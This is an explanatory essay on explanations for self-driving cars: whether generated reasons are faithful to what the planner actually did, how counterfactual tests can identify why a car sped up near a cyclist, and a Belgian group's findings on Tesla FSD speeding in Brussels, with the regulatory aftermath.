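*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) pairs two networks. The first, a controller, predicts the car's acceleration and change of course from the last four camera frames and measurements such as the car's speed. Like Kim and Canny's steering network, it uses attention weights. The second network writes a sentence, such as "the car slows down because the light is red", one word at a time. It receives the controller's two predictions as a basis for describing the action.

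To give it a basis for the reason as well, Kim and colleagues linked its attention to the controller's. With strong alignment, the text network uses the image features that the controller attended to. With weak alignment, it has its own attention map, and training adds a penalty when the two maps differ:

penalty = λ Σᵢ αᵢ (log αᵢ − log βᵢ)

Here αᵢ is the controller's attention to location *i*, βᵢ is the text network's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the two maps are identical. For comparison, they trained a version with no penalty, whose output they call a rationalization, meaning a justification that ignores how the controller reached its decision. In all three versions, they trained the controller first and froze it, so the words could not affect the driving.

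The training sentences come from BDD-X, a dataset that Kim and colleagues built from 6,984 dashcam videos, about 77 hours of driving. They asked online workers to imagine being a driving instructor and write down what the driver did and why. The workers were guessing at a human driver's reasons, and the text network learned to give similar guesses for the controller's decisions instead. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the workers' reasons are rationalizations, and that no human can give a true account of what the controller was doing.

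Three judges then rated the output for 250 video clips. A sentence counted as correct if at least two of them accepted it.

| Version | Correct descriptions ("the car slows down") | Correct explanations ("because the light is red") |
|---|---|---|
| Weak alignment | 93.5% | 66.0% |
| Strong alignment | 90.8% | 62.4% |
| No alignment | 92.8% | 64.0% |

All three versions were much better at describing what the car did than at explaining why. The difference between weak alignment and no alignment was two percentage points, or five clips out of 250, which could easily be chance. Alignment had a clearer advantage in an automatic comparison with the workers' sentences (69.5 against 62.0 on a measure of shared wording). Still, the judges accepted explanations about as often from a text network that didn't have to follow the controller's attention as from one that did.

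Alignment may help in individual cases. In one scene, the controller attended to the vehicle ahead. The aligned versions' explanation was that this vehicle was moving slowly, while the unaligned version's was that the car was turning right. But Kim and colleagues did not filter out attended regions that had no effect on the controller, leaving that to later work. The controller used for the aligned explanations was also inaccurate, with an average acceleration error of 2.68 metres per second squared, more than three times the 0.8 in the first cyclist example.

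### Picking reasons from a list

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*, replaced free-form sentences with a fixed list of reasons. Their network takes an image and predicts yes or no for each of four actions (move forward, stop or slow down, go left, go right) and 21 reasons, such as "traffic light is green". They trained it on BDD-OIA, a set of 22,924 short clips of busy streets that online workers had labelled with the same actions and reasons.

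An object detector proposes objects, and a selector picks the ten that seem most relevant. Their features, combined with features of the whole scene, feed both the actions and the reasons. Training minimises

action error + λ × reason error.

Xu and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the network's answers that match the labels) with recall (the share of the labels that it finds):

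F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With λ = 1, the overall F1 was 0.734 for actions and 0.422 for reasons. Without training on reasons, the action score was only 0.675, so learning the reasons improved the actions. That improvement doesn't show that the network acts on the reasons it outputs. Neither output feeds into the other, so the network could output "stop" together with "road is clear". The reasons also depended surprisingly little on which objects the selector picked. When it picked ten at random, the score for reasons fell only from 0.422 to 0.413.

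The checklist can't express "speeding up to pass the cyclist". Its four actions don't include accelerating, and the only reason that mentions cyclists, "obstacle: rider", is a reason to stop or slow down. The closest the network could get is probably "move forward" because "road is clear". The labels also record which actions were possible in the scene, not which one the driver chose. Xu and colleagues had a good reason for this, since a driver who goes straight might also have been free to turn. But it means the reasons explain why an action was acceptable, not why the car preferred it.

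Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving*, connected the two outputs by feeding the probabilities of the four actions into the part of the model that picks the reasons. The score for reasons rose to 0.551, but the action score, 0.710, was a little lower than Xu and colleagues'. The model scored 0.487 on a new joint measure, which counts an action and a reason only if both match the labels and belong together. They mistakenly treat this F1 score as a share of cases when they say the model makes the correct decision for the correct reason in 48.73% of cases. "Correct" here also means only that a labeller chose the same reason.

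In an experiment by Hosseini Azad and colleagues, the network scored 0.607 for reasons when it received the labelled actions and 0.542 when it received predicted ones. Receiving the labelled action therefore helps it predict the reason a person would give. This should reduce contradictions between the action and the reason, but the action influences the reason, much as it does when someone makes up an excuse. They calculate the accompanying heat map half from the action and half from the reason, so when it highlights a cyclist, readers can't tell whether the cyclist influenced the driving or only the explanation.

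The F1 for "obstacle: rider" was just 0.114. Riders seem to be rare in the labels, with 233 examples in Hosseini Azad and colleagues' 2026 table. Xu and colleagues' table lists 5,255 examples for riders and 233 for cars, but the two tables contain the same numbers in the same order beside differently ordered labels, so one must be misaligned. The 2026 table is more plausible, since cars block a car's way far more often than cyclists do.

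### Writing the reason before the trajectory

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model that writes its reasoning before generating a trajectory. It belongs to the same family as Alpamayo 1, the model in Panda and colleagues' object-removal study. The language model takes in the camera images and the car's recent motion and writes a sentence or two. A separate decoder then generates the trajectory from the language model's internal activations for the images, the motion and the words. Writing the reasoning takes about 70 of the 99 milliseconds needed for each plan.

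In this design the words can affect the trajectory, which they couldn't in either of the older designs. But the decoder also has access to the images and the motion, so it could produce a sensible trajectory without using the words.

The model learned to write explanations from 700,000 labelled video segments. Each label pairs a decision from a fixed list, such as accelerating to pass a slower road user, with its causes. Human labellers look for causes in the two seconds before the decision and only then watch what the driver did, which keeps later events out of the reasons. Other AI models wrote most of the labels using a similar procedure.

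Under the labelling rules, annotators also name the immediate cause rather than background conditions, for example a stopped car ahead rather than the red light it is waiting at. An annotator labelling an overtake will therefore probably name the slow cyclist and leave out the free oncoming lane. Yet in the earlier example, the car sped up instead of slowing down because the lane was free.

NVIDIA's researchers measured how well the words matched the trajectory in a small version of the model with 0.5 billion parameters. A program converts the trajectory into simple manoeuvres such as "gentle accelerate" or "steer left", extracts the intended behaviour from the text, and compares the two. The score is 1 if they agree on both speed and steering and 0 otherwise. Another AI model grades the reasoning from 0 to 5 against the labelled reasoning. After training the driving model on the labelled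 examples, the researchers trained it further with different rewards.

| Rewards in the further training | Reasoning grade | Consistency of words and trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 0.62 |
| Reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 |
| Reasoning and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning, consistency and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 |

In the second row, rewarding good reasoning produced much better explanations by the grader's standard, but the share that matched the planned driving fell to about half. Rewarding consistency reversed most of that drop. In one example, the model wrote that it would stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but its trajectory stopped halfway and did not start again. After the further training, the trajectory included every step.

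A score of 0.85 still covers only the stated action, not the reason given for it, so "speeding up to pass the cyclist" and "speeding up because the limit has risen" get the same score for the same trajectory. Later versions, such as Alpamayo 1.5, may score differently.

Alpamayo-R1, which writes out its reasoning, also drives better than a model that outputs only a trajectory. On difficult recorded scenes its average error was 0.868 metres instead of 0.994, and in 75 simulated scenes it left the road in 11% of runs instead of 17%. This improvement doesn't show that the trajectory depends on the reasoning. Learning to write reasons could have given Alpamayo-R1 better internal features, whether or not the decoder uses the words. Xu and colleagues' network also improved when it learned reasons, even though its reasons could not influence its actions.

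### Why a matching reason can still be wrong

Suppose two planners each accelerate at 1.2 metres per second squared near a cyclist and output "speeding up to pass the cyclist". A person who watches the video writes the same explanation. Removing the cyclist lowers the first planner's acceleration to 0.8 but doesn't change the second's. The second planner holds its speed only when its motion record is changed so that it no longer shows the car accelerating. Both planners' explanations match the person's, but only the first planner's is faithful, because the cyclist affected only that planner's acceleration.

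A faithful explanation can also score badly. Shi and colleagues traced a network's decision to go forward to a green reflection. If the network's explanation had cited that reflection, a labeller would have marked it wrong, and training on human reasons would have taught the network to cite something more sensible. Comparing explanations with human reasons therefore penalises faithful ones when the decision has a bad basis, which is when an engineer most needs to know what the basis was.

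Agreement with people still shows that a model can produce relevant, understandable sentences, and a sentence that contradicts what everyone can see is a good reason to look for a fault.

### Rewriting the reason

If a model writes its reasoning first, the most direct test is to change the words, keep the images and motion record the same, and generate the trajectory again. These results are invented.

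| Reasoning given to the decoder | Planned acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| "Speeding up to pass the cyclist" (original) | 1.2 |
| "Accelerating to overtake the bike" | 1.2 |
| "Speeding up because the limit has risen" | 1.2 |
| "Slowing down behind the cyclist" | 0.7 |
| None | 1.1 |

Replacing "speeding up" with "slowing down" lowers the acceleration by 0.5, but the car still accelerates. Changing the stated reason, which mentions the cyclist, has no effect. Most of the decision must therefore come from the images and the motion record. The paraphrase in the second row also leaves the acceleration unchanged, which suggests that the decoder is reacting to meaning rather than to unfamiliar wording.

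Manalu and colleagues apply tests of this kind to driving models. They measure how the meaning of the reasoning affects the trajectory. They also remove the object that the reasoning identified, have the model reason and plan again, and see how both outputs change. If the model stops mentioning a removed cyclist but plans the same speed, the cyclist was influencing the words but not the driving. If the speed changes too, the cyclist was influencing both, but possibly separately. One can test this by removing the cyclist from the images while giving the decoder the original sentence. If the car still speeds up as if to overtake, the cyclist was influencing the speed through the words.

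Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, found little sign that a model's written reasoning determines its driving plan. They trained vision-language models to write reasoning and then plan, using data from nuPlan, a public collection of recorded drives with a simulator. Removing the reasoning changed the planning scores only slightly, whereas removing the car's motion and route information lowered them a lot. They suggest that the reasoning is a by-product of training and doesn't produce the plan. The large drop is weak evidence for this, because any planner would do worse without knowing its own speed. The small change without the reasoning is stronger evidence, although the reasoning may have mattered in a few scenes without much effect on the average score.

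When a model's trajectory does follow its words, an error in those words could make the plan worse. For example, if the model writes that the road is clear when a cyclist is in the way, that faithful explanation could help cause a crash.

### Scoring six driving rules

The planner in *Learning to Explain While Planning* scores six driving rules instead of generating free text. The rules cover avoiding collisions, obeying the speed limit, making progress along the route, staying in the lane, comfort, and staying within the car's physical limits. A developer could turn the highest-scoring rule into a sentence such as "speeding up to make progress".

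Each rule has a cost *J* that is near zero when the trajectory obeys the rule and rises as the violation gets worse. The collision rule, for instance, asks for a gap in metres of

0.5 + 0.8*c* + *c*²/8

where *c* is the speed, in metres per second, at which the car is closing on the other road user. A car at 30 km/h behind a cyclist at 15 km/h closes at 4.2 metres per second, so the rule asks for about 6 metres. If the plan brings the car closer than that, the cost rises.

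The score comes from the gradient of this cost with respect to the *D* numbers that make up the trajectory *X*:

pressure = √[ (1/*D*) Σ (∂*J*/∂*X*_d)² ]

score = log(1 + pressure / typical pressure for that rule)

A high score means that a small change to the trajectory would greatly change how well it obeys the rule. Calculating the gradients for every plan is slow, but the part of the network trained to estimate the scores adds no measurable delay.

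These scores measure how strongly each rule would push on the finished plan, not how strongly the rule shaped it. Suppose the car misreads a 30 km/h limit as 50 and plans to reach 35 km/h near the cyclist. The plan is well under 50, so the speed-limit score is close to zero, yet the misread limit may be why the car accelerated. A rule with a low score may therefore still have affected the plan, and to find out, an engineer would have to change the limit to 30 and run the planner again.

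The researchers tested the scores in two ways, both in simulation. First, they compared the estimates with the gradients. The two agreed on the highest-scoring rule in about 71% of frames. In the rest, a sentence based on the top estimate would name a different rule from the highest-scoring one according to the gradients.

They then checked whether a high score was followed by the matching kind of problem, within two seconds for collisions and eight seconds for the other rules. On the main test set, the rank correlation between the estimated score and the later risk was 0.16 for collisions, 0.30 for speeding and 0.32 for poor progress. Shuffling the scores in time within each scene reduced the correlations to nearly zero, so the link isn't just due to some scenes being riskier than others. Collision risk was about 1.6 times the usual rate in the tenth of frames with the highest collision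 scores.

This is decent evidence that the scores contain a fairly weak warning, but it does little to explain why the planner chose its trajectory. A separate program that measured the gap to the cyclist could also predict trouble without any connection to the planner's decision. The researchers leave tests that intervene on the planner to future work.

### What passengers make of explanations

Passengers usually can't tell whether an explanation is faithful, but they react to what it reveals. *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 39 people in an immersive driving simulator. Each participant received both vague and specific explanations, and the simulated car's perception system sometimes made mistakes. A vague explanation might mention an obstacle without identifying it, so only a specific one can reveal that the car has mistaken a cyclist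 for something else.

Participants felt safer with specific explanations when the perception system made few errors, but grew more anxious when those explanations exposed errors. Vague explanations hid the errors, but people felt less safe with them than with specific explanations from an accurate car. *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023), an earlier paper from the same group that also had 39 participants, found less difference between the two kinds. Both had similar positive effects on perceived safety and anxiety, but only specific explanations affected how much people wanted to take over the driving.

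The study tested only 39 people in a simulator, and they knew they couldn't get hurt. More anxiety isn't necessarily a bad result either. If the car keeps mistaking cyclists for signposts, a passenger should be worried, and a driver responsible for supervising it should be ready to brake.

An explanation that reassures people and one that helps find a fault can need opposite wording. When a car passes a cyclist, "Passing an obstacle" sounds fine whether or not the car has recognised the cyclist. "Passing a signpost" is alarming to anyone who can see the cyclist, but an engineer would know from it to start with the classifier. Kim and colleagues wrote in 2018 that rationalizations can help people accept a self-driving car but are less useful for understanding what caused its behaviour. A company that chose its wording by passenger ratings alone could end up hiding the errors its engineers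 need to find. Similarly, rewarding Alpamayo-R1 for good reasoning alone made its words match its driving less often.

The car can store the detected class, the predicted path and the planned speed for engineers, and tell the passenger only "passing a cyclist". The short version can omit details, but it should come from the same record. If the car classified the object as a signpost, it shouldn't tell the passenger that it is passing a cyclist.

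## Working out why one car sped up near a cyclist

An investigator who wants to know why a car sped up near a cyclist has to run several tests and compare the results, because different causes can give the same result in any one test. Five tests cover most of the possible causes: reading the object record, removing the cyclist, changing the speed-limit sign, varying the car's speed while keeping the images fixed, and suppressing the network's internal cyclist feature.

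### What each cause predicts

The table below shows how these tests apply to the five possible causes. Its entries are inferences from how the methods work, not a published protocol. They assume that only one cause is at work and that replaying the unedited data reproduces the original plan. The last two causes are broad, so the table uses a speed sign as an example of something else in the scene and a record of recent acceleration as an example of a cause outside the scene.

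| Cause | Read the object record | Remove the cyclist | Change the sign to a lower limit | Make the car's recorded speed steady | Suppress the cyclist feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car missed or misclassified the cyclist | No cyclist, or the wrong class | Little change | Acceleration may fall | Little change | Little change, feature already low |
| It predicted that the cyclist would stay clear | Cyclist, with a path along the kerb | Little change | Acceleration may fall | Little change | Little change, feature high |
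| It sped up to pass | Cyclist, with a path along the kerb | Acceleration falls | Acceleration may fall | Little change | Acceleration falls |
| Something else in the scene (a speed sign) | Cyclist, correctly classified | Little change, or acceleration rises | Acceleration falls | Little change | Little change, or acceleration rises |
| A cause outside the scene (recent acceleration) | Cyclist, correctly classified | Little change | Little change | Acceleration falls | Little change |

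"Little change" means no more than the investigator gets by running the unedited scene repeatedly.

The first two causes explain why the car didn't slow down, but not why it sped up. A car that fails to detect the cyclist drives as if the road were empty, and it speeds up for whatever reason it otherwise would, often because it is below the speed limit. The other three causes explain why the car sped up instead of holding its speed. A full answer will often need one cause from each group.

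Some pairs stay hard or impossible to separate:

- A missed cyclist and one that the car expected to stay clear differ only in the object record and the level of the feature. If the model has no object list and nobody has found a trustworthy cyclist feature, the five tests can't separate them.
- A cyclist expected to stay clear and a speed sign can match in every column. Both may be true, and moving the cyclist further into the road shows whether the prediction mattered.
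- If the real cause was a gap in the traffic or the route, all four of the tests that change something give little change. The investigator has to fill the gap or change the route command.
- A planner that speeds up to pass and one that has merely learned to speed up near cyclists fall in the same row. Filling the oncoming lane can separate them.

Suppose the car planned to accelerate at 1.2 metres per second squared, and this figure varies by about 0.1 across repeated runs of the unedited scene. The object record contains a cyclist with a predicted path along the kerb. The other tests give these invented results.

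| Test | Planned acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| Cyclist removed | 1.3 |
| Sign changed from 50 to 30 | 0.1 |
| Recorded speed made steady | 1.1 |
| Cyclist feature suppressed | 1.2 |
| Extra test: cyclist moved 1 metre further into the road | −0.4 |

The first four results suggest that the car sped up because of the sign. The extra test shows that the planner also responds to the cyclist's position. So the car accelerated instead of holding its speed because of the limit, and it accelerated instead of slowing because the cyclist was close enough to the kerb.

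It makes sense to check the object record first, because that requires no new runs, and then to change the car's recorded speed, which only means editing some numbers. Editing images takes longer. Suppressing a feature comes last, because the investigator first has to find a reliable one. If no single change alters the plan much, either of two causes may have been enough to make the car speed up, and the investigator should change both together.

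### Four hundred kilometres around Brussels

Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety, studied Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in July 2026 without access to any of the internal tests. Its testers could only drive the car, film it and read the screen. They covered about 400 km over three days, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026).

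The car exceeded the limit on 55% of the 30 km/h stretches tested in the Brussels region, averaging 44 km/h when it did. On stretches with no vehicle ahead and no red light, that rose to 59%, with an average of about 46 km/h, according to Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België*. In 20 km/h residential zones, the car exceeded the limit in 5 of 12 cases, averaging 26 km/h.

The screen showed the wrong limit on about 90% of the 30 km/h stretches. The car often read the sign correctly and showed 30, then switched to 50 a few seconds later without passing another sign. Jalopnik's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* compares the Tesla with a Citroën C3, whose ordinary sign-recognition system got all seven signs right, while the Tesla got one. The sample is small, but it makes unreadable signs an unlikely explanation. Since the Tesla often read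 the sign correctly, the error probably came later, when the software determined which limit still applied.

The group also tested six cycle streets, where the limit is 30 km/h and cars may not overtake cyclists. The screen didn't show the correct limit in any of them, and the car repeatedly tried to overtake. On one drive it tried four times to pass the same cyclist, and the supervising driver aborted every attempt.

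Johanna.be otherwise found the car generally cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists, and it often let them go first. It also slowed for a cat. This is fairly good evidence against a general failure to detect people and bicycles, although a car that detects most cyclists can still miss one.

The 55% figure is also a useful baseline for interpreting a video of a Tesla speeding near a cyclist. It comes from 30 km/h stretches in general, not from encounters with cyclists specifically. If the car speeds on more than half of such streets anyway, one clip of it speeding past a cyclist is weak evidence that the cyclist affected its speed.

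### Which limit did the planner use?

The car may have sped up because its software took the limit to be 50. Johanna.be says that the display error may mislead drivers while contributing to the system's own speeding. Autoblog.nl goes further and says that the car adjusted its speed to the new limit. The number on the screen doesn't prove this, because the screen and the planned speed are both outputs of the software and don't have to depend on the same value.

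News coverage has confused the speed limit shown on the car's screen with the speed the car drove. *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) describes the car as cruising through the zones at 50 km/h, which was the limit on the screen. The car averaged 44 km/h on the stretches where it was speeding.

The percentages don't establish a link either. If the screen was wrong on 90% of stretches and the car sped on 55%, then on at least 35% the screen showed a wrong limit and the car did not speed, though traffic or junctions may have held it back. Both happened on at least 45% of stretches, but with the screen wrong so often, about nine in ten cases of speeding would coincide with a wrong limit even if the two were unrelated. Evidence of a link would be that the car sped more often where the screen was wrong than where it was right, and the screen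 was probably right on too few stretches to tell.

Tesla's software also has other ways to choose a speed. It gets speed limits from cameras and map data, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2026). In Europe it has offered "Contextual Max Speed", which adapts to the flow of traffic, and "Speed Offset", which lets the driver allow the car to exceed the limit by some amount. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, explains that the contextual setting lets the car follow other traffic when the limit it has detected is uncertain or inaccurate. A limit that changes from 30 to 50 without a new sign could well count as uncertain.

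The testers had switched the offset off, so it seems to be a coincidence that the average speed Johanna.be measured was almost exactly the maximum the offset would have allowed. At the time, the offset allowed up to 50% above the detected limit, which is 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone.

Speeding was slightly more common on stretches with no car ahead, where following the car in front can't explain it. The planner may have learned how fast people usually drive on streets that look like this one. The average of 26 km/h in residential zones hints that the street affects the planner's speed, though a narrow street with parked cars would slow almost any planner.

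An investigator inside Tesla could tell these explanations apart by replaying the drive and changing one input at a time. As an invented example, suppose three planners all choose 44 km/h while the screen shows a limit of 50. One bases its speed on the displayed limit, one matches the traffic, and one relies on how the street looks.

| Change in the replay | Works from the displayed limit | Matches traffic | Goes by the look of the street |
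|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| Limit set to 30 throughout the software | 30 | 44 | 44 |
| Other traffic slowed to 30 | 44 | 30 | 44 |
| Street redrawn as narrow and residential | 44 | 44 | 32 |

The investigator has to change the limit everywhere the software uses it, because changing only the number sent to the screen would leave all three planners at 44. A real planner may also combine the three, and then each change would lower the speed by part of the difference.

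An end-to-end model may have no single number for the speed limit that the planner has to use. If the network reads signs directly from the images, the investigator could edit the sign in the images, or look for an internal representation of the limit and replace its value with the one from a street where the network had registered 30. If the planned speed then dropped after the replacement, that would show that the planner uses that representation, whatever limit the screen displays.

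Outsiders can easily check in the videos whether the car begins to accelerate before or after the display switches to 50. If it regularly accelerates first, the switch on the screen is a poor explanation. If it accelerates afterwards, the displayed limit is a more plausible explanation. However, the software may hold a limit internally for a moment before showing it.

### Why did it try to overtake four times?

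The four attempts to pass one cyclist are closer to the original question, and the five causes are not equally likely here. The car probably detected a slower road user ahead and planned to pass, since it would have had no reason to go around a cyclist it hadn't detected.

The car's own earlier acceleration is also unlikely to explain all four attempts. Each time the driver stepped in, the car's speed and position changed, so the later attempts began with a different record of recent motion. This was an accidental version of the test that varies the car's own speed, but a rough one, because the images changed too and the model might have retained information from its earlier attempts.

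A wrong speed limit could have contributed. A car has more to gain by passing a cyclist riding at 15 km/h if it is using a limit of 50 km/h instead of 30. But even at 30 the cyclist is slow enough to be worth overtaking, so correcting the limit might not stop the attempts. Overtaking is wrong on a cycle street because it is banned there at any speed.

Johanna.be concludes that the system neither recognises cycle streets nor responds properly to them. Its tests support the second claim better than the first. The network might detect the cycle-street sign but give it too little weight, as Alpamayo did with obstacles that a probe could find. Replaying the approach with and without the sign would show whether the sign affects the plan. If it doesn't, a probe trained to recognise cycle streets could help show whether the network fails to represent them or represents them but doesn't use them in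 planning. A heat map would help little, because it can't mark a rule that the network never learned.

The most likely explanation is that the car sped up to pass a cyclist it had registered, on a street where it didn't apply the ban. The driver's repeated interventions are good evidence that something about the situation kept producing the same plan. We can't tell from Johanna.be's tests how much of the planned speed came from the cyclist and how much from the speed limit.

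### The replies, and a vote that moved

Tesla and RDW, the Dutch authority that first approved the system, did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment. In a study released earlier in September, Tesla said that its cars don't speed excessively and match the surrounding traffic when the system is driving. Even if that is true on average, it doesn't address the finding about stretches with no vehicle ahead.

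Flanders had approved the system in June after a 5,000 km test phase, according to newmobility.news' *Flanders allows Tesla’s FSD Supervised on public roads (update)* (2026). Xavier Lesenne, a spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry, told Reuters that it was "a learning system" that processes new information and adapts over time. He said the driver remains fully responsible, and that Tesla's data shows significant potential for preventing accidents. None of this explains why the car tried to overtake. The reason is also harder to find later if the system changes over time, because an investigator needs the version of the software that was driving in July.

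Tesla had said that EU countries might vote on approving the system across the bloc on 6 October. That didn't happen. The committee's agenda for the day listed only 25 minutes of further discussion, according to CNA's *EU vote on Tesla's supervised self-driving system pushed back*. Approval needs the support of 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. At the start of December the vote was still to come, possibly on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). (ETSC is the European Transport Safety Council, which has urged countries to reject the speed offset and the contextual setting.)

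The rules for the system's speed changed in the meantime. On 6 October, Germany's transport minister announced a deal with Tesla to limit the offset to 10% and promised to support rapid approval. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) reports that RDW approved the new cap on 3 November. The offset now returns to zero each time the car starts, and other speed-related functions are off by default, though RDW doesn't specify which. The system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe.

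The cap wouldn't fix the problem Johanna.be found, because the testers had the offset switched off and the car applies the margin to the limit it recognises. If it mistakes a 30 km/h zone for a 50 km/h zone, a 10% margin allows 55 km/h. A later update requires the driver to confirm any maximum speed above the displayed limit, and makes the sign on the screen pulse red when the car is speeding, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*. If the warning also relies on the displayed limit, a car doing 44 km/h in a 30 km/h zone with 50 on the screen would trigger neither the confirmation nor the warning.

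Still, if Johanna.be repeated its drives after the update and the speeding had largely disappeared, the functions that are now off by default would be the most likely cause. The comparison would be imperfect, since Tesla may have changed other things in the same update.

### Who can run which test

Tesla could run all five tests on its own system if it kept the inputs and the software version. Its published evidence for European approval compares collision rates across its fleet. Tesla says that these fleet-wide studies don't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation. Better controls would make the safety comparison fairer, but they wouldn't show why one car accelerated.

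Regulators can test how the car behaves and ask the company for data. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. RDW also used data from 1.8 million km of European driving, and says it checked how Tesla collected and analysed its data. That check matters because, according to ETSC, Reuters reported in June that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety figures. RDW's account doesn't mention editing the inputs to a recorded decision or changing the network's internal features. RDW may have done such work without publishing it, since it says it sometimes can't give details because the information is commercially sensitive.

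A regulator with a test track can learn a lot about why the car sped up without examining the network's internals. It can put up a 30 sign and then a 50 sign on the same stretch, send a dummy cyclist along the kerb or leave the road empty, and have the car approach at a steady speed or while accelerating. With enough repetitions, it could estimate how much the cyclist, the sign and the approach speed each make the car speed up or slow down, alone and in combination. But it can't change only the recorded speed on a track while keeping the images exactly the same.

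Outsiders such as Johanna.be are limited to public roads, where they can't change the signs or arrange the traffic. They could still drive the same street many times with and without a volunteer cyclist. If the car's screen draws the cyclist, the display can serve as a partial object record, but, as with the displayed speed limit, the planner may be using something else. Academic researchers can run every test in the table on published models such as Alpamayo, but the results don't establish what Tesla's network does.

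### What cars have to record

Most recording rules cover crashes or who was driving. The EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019 requires new cars to have an event data recorder, which stores speed, braking and similar data from shortly before a collision until just after it. US federal rules specify what such a recorder must store if the carmaker fits one. These recorders would normally store nothing about an overtaking attempt that the driver aborts, because there is no crash.

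UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, requires a record of when the system was switched on or off, when it signalled the driver to take over and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. That record can show whether the person or the software was driving. The regulation doesn't apply to a driver-assistance system like Tesla's, and the record wouldn't show whether a cyclist or a speed limit had affected the car's plan.

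An EU privacy rule, in a text published by the Council of the EU, limits the speeding data a car may keep. Intelligent speed assistance, which warns drivers when they exceed the limit, may not continuously record data on speeding or keep or transmit data on particular incidents, with exceptions such as data the function itself needs. The rule covers the assistance function and wouldn't necessarily stop a carmaker from logging what its planner did, but an investigator probably won't find a ready-made history of speeding in that system's data.

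With approval, Tesla also has to report safety-critical incidents to RDW and submit performance reports at least once a year, according to Electrek (2026). RDW has since made the reports monthly for the time being. In June, RDW said that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". RDW didn't define a relevant incident in its statement, so it is unclear whether four aborted attempts to overtake a cyclist would count.

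Some rules come closer to requiring an explanation of the cause. When an American carmaker recalls a vehicle, it has to describe the defect, and Waymo's recall report on the school buses identified the software change behind the problem. That explains a group of incidents rather than one decision. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who can investigate individual incidents to understand and reduce risks, without assigning blame. But it covers only vehicles authorised as self-driving, which excludes systems that a driver must supervise.

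None of these rules requires a carmaker to show which input changed a planned speed. A rule could require cars to record enough data to replay the decision: the sensor data, the car's recent motion, the route, every speed limit the software held, the software version and any random seed. Storing this continuously would take a lot of space and raise privacy problems, but a car could save the last 30 seconds whenever the driver intervenes, which would have produced four recordings for the cyclist in Brussels.
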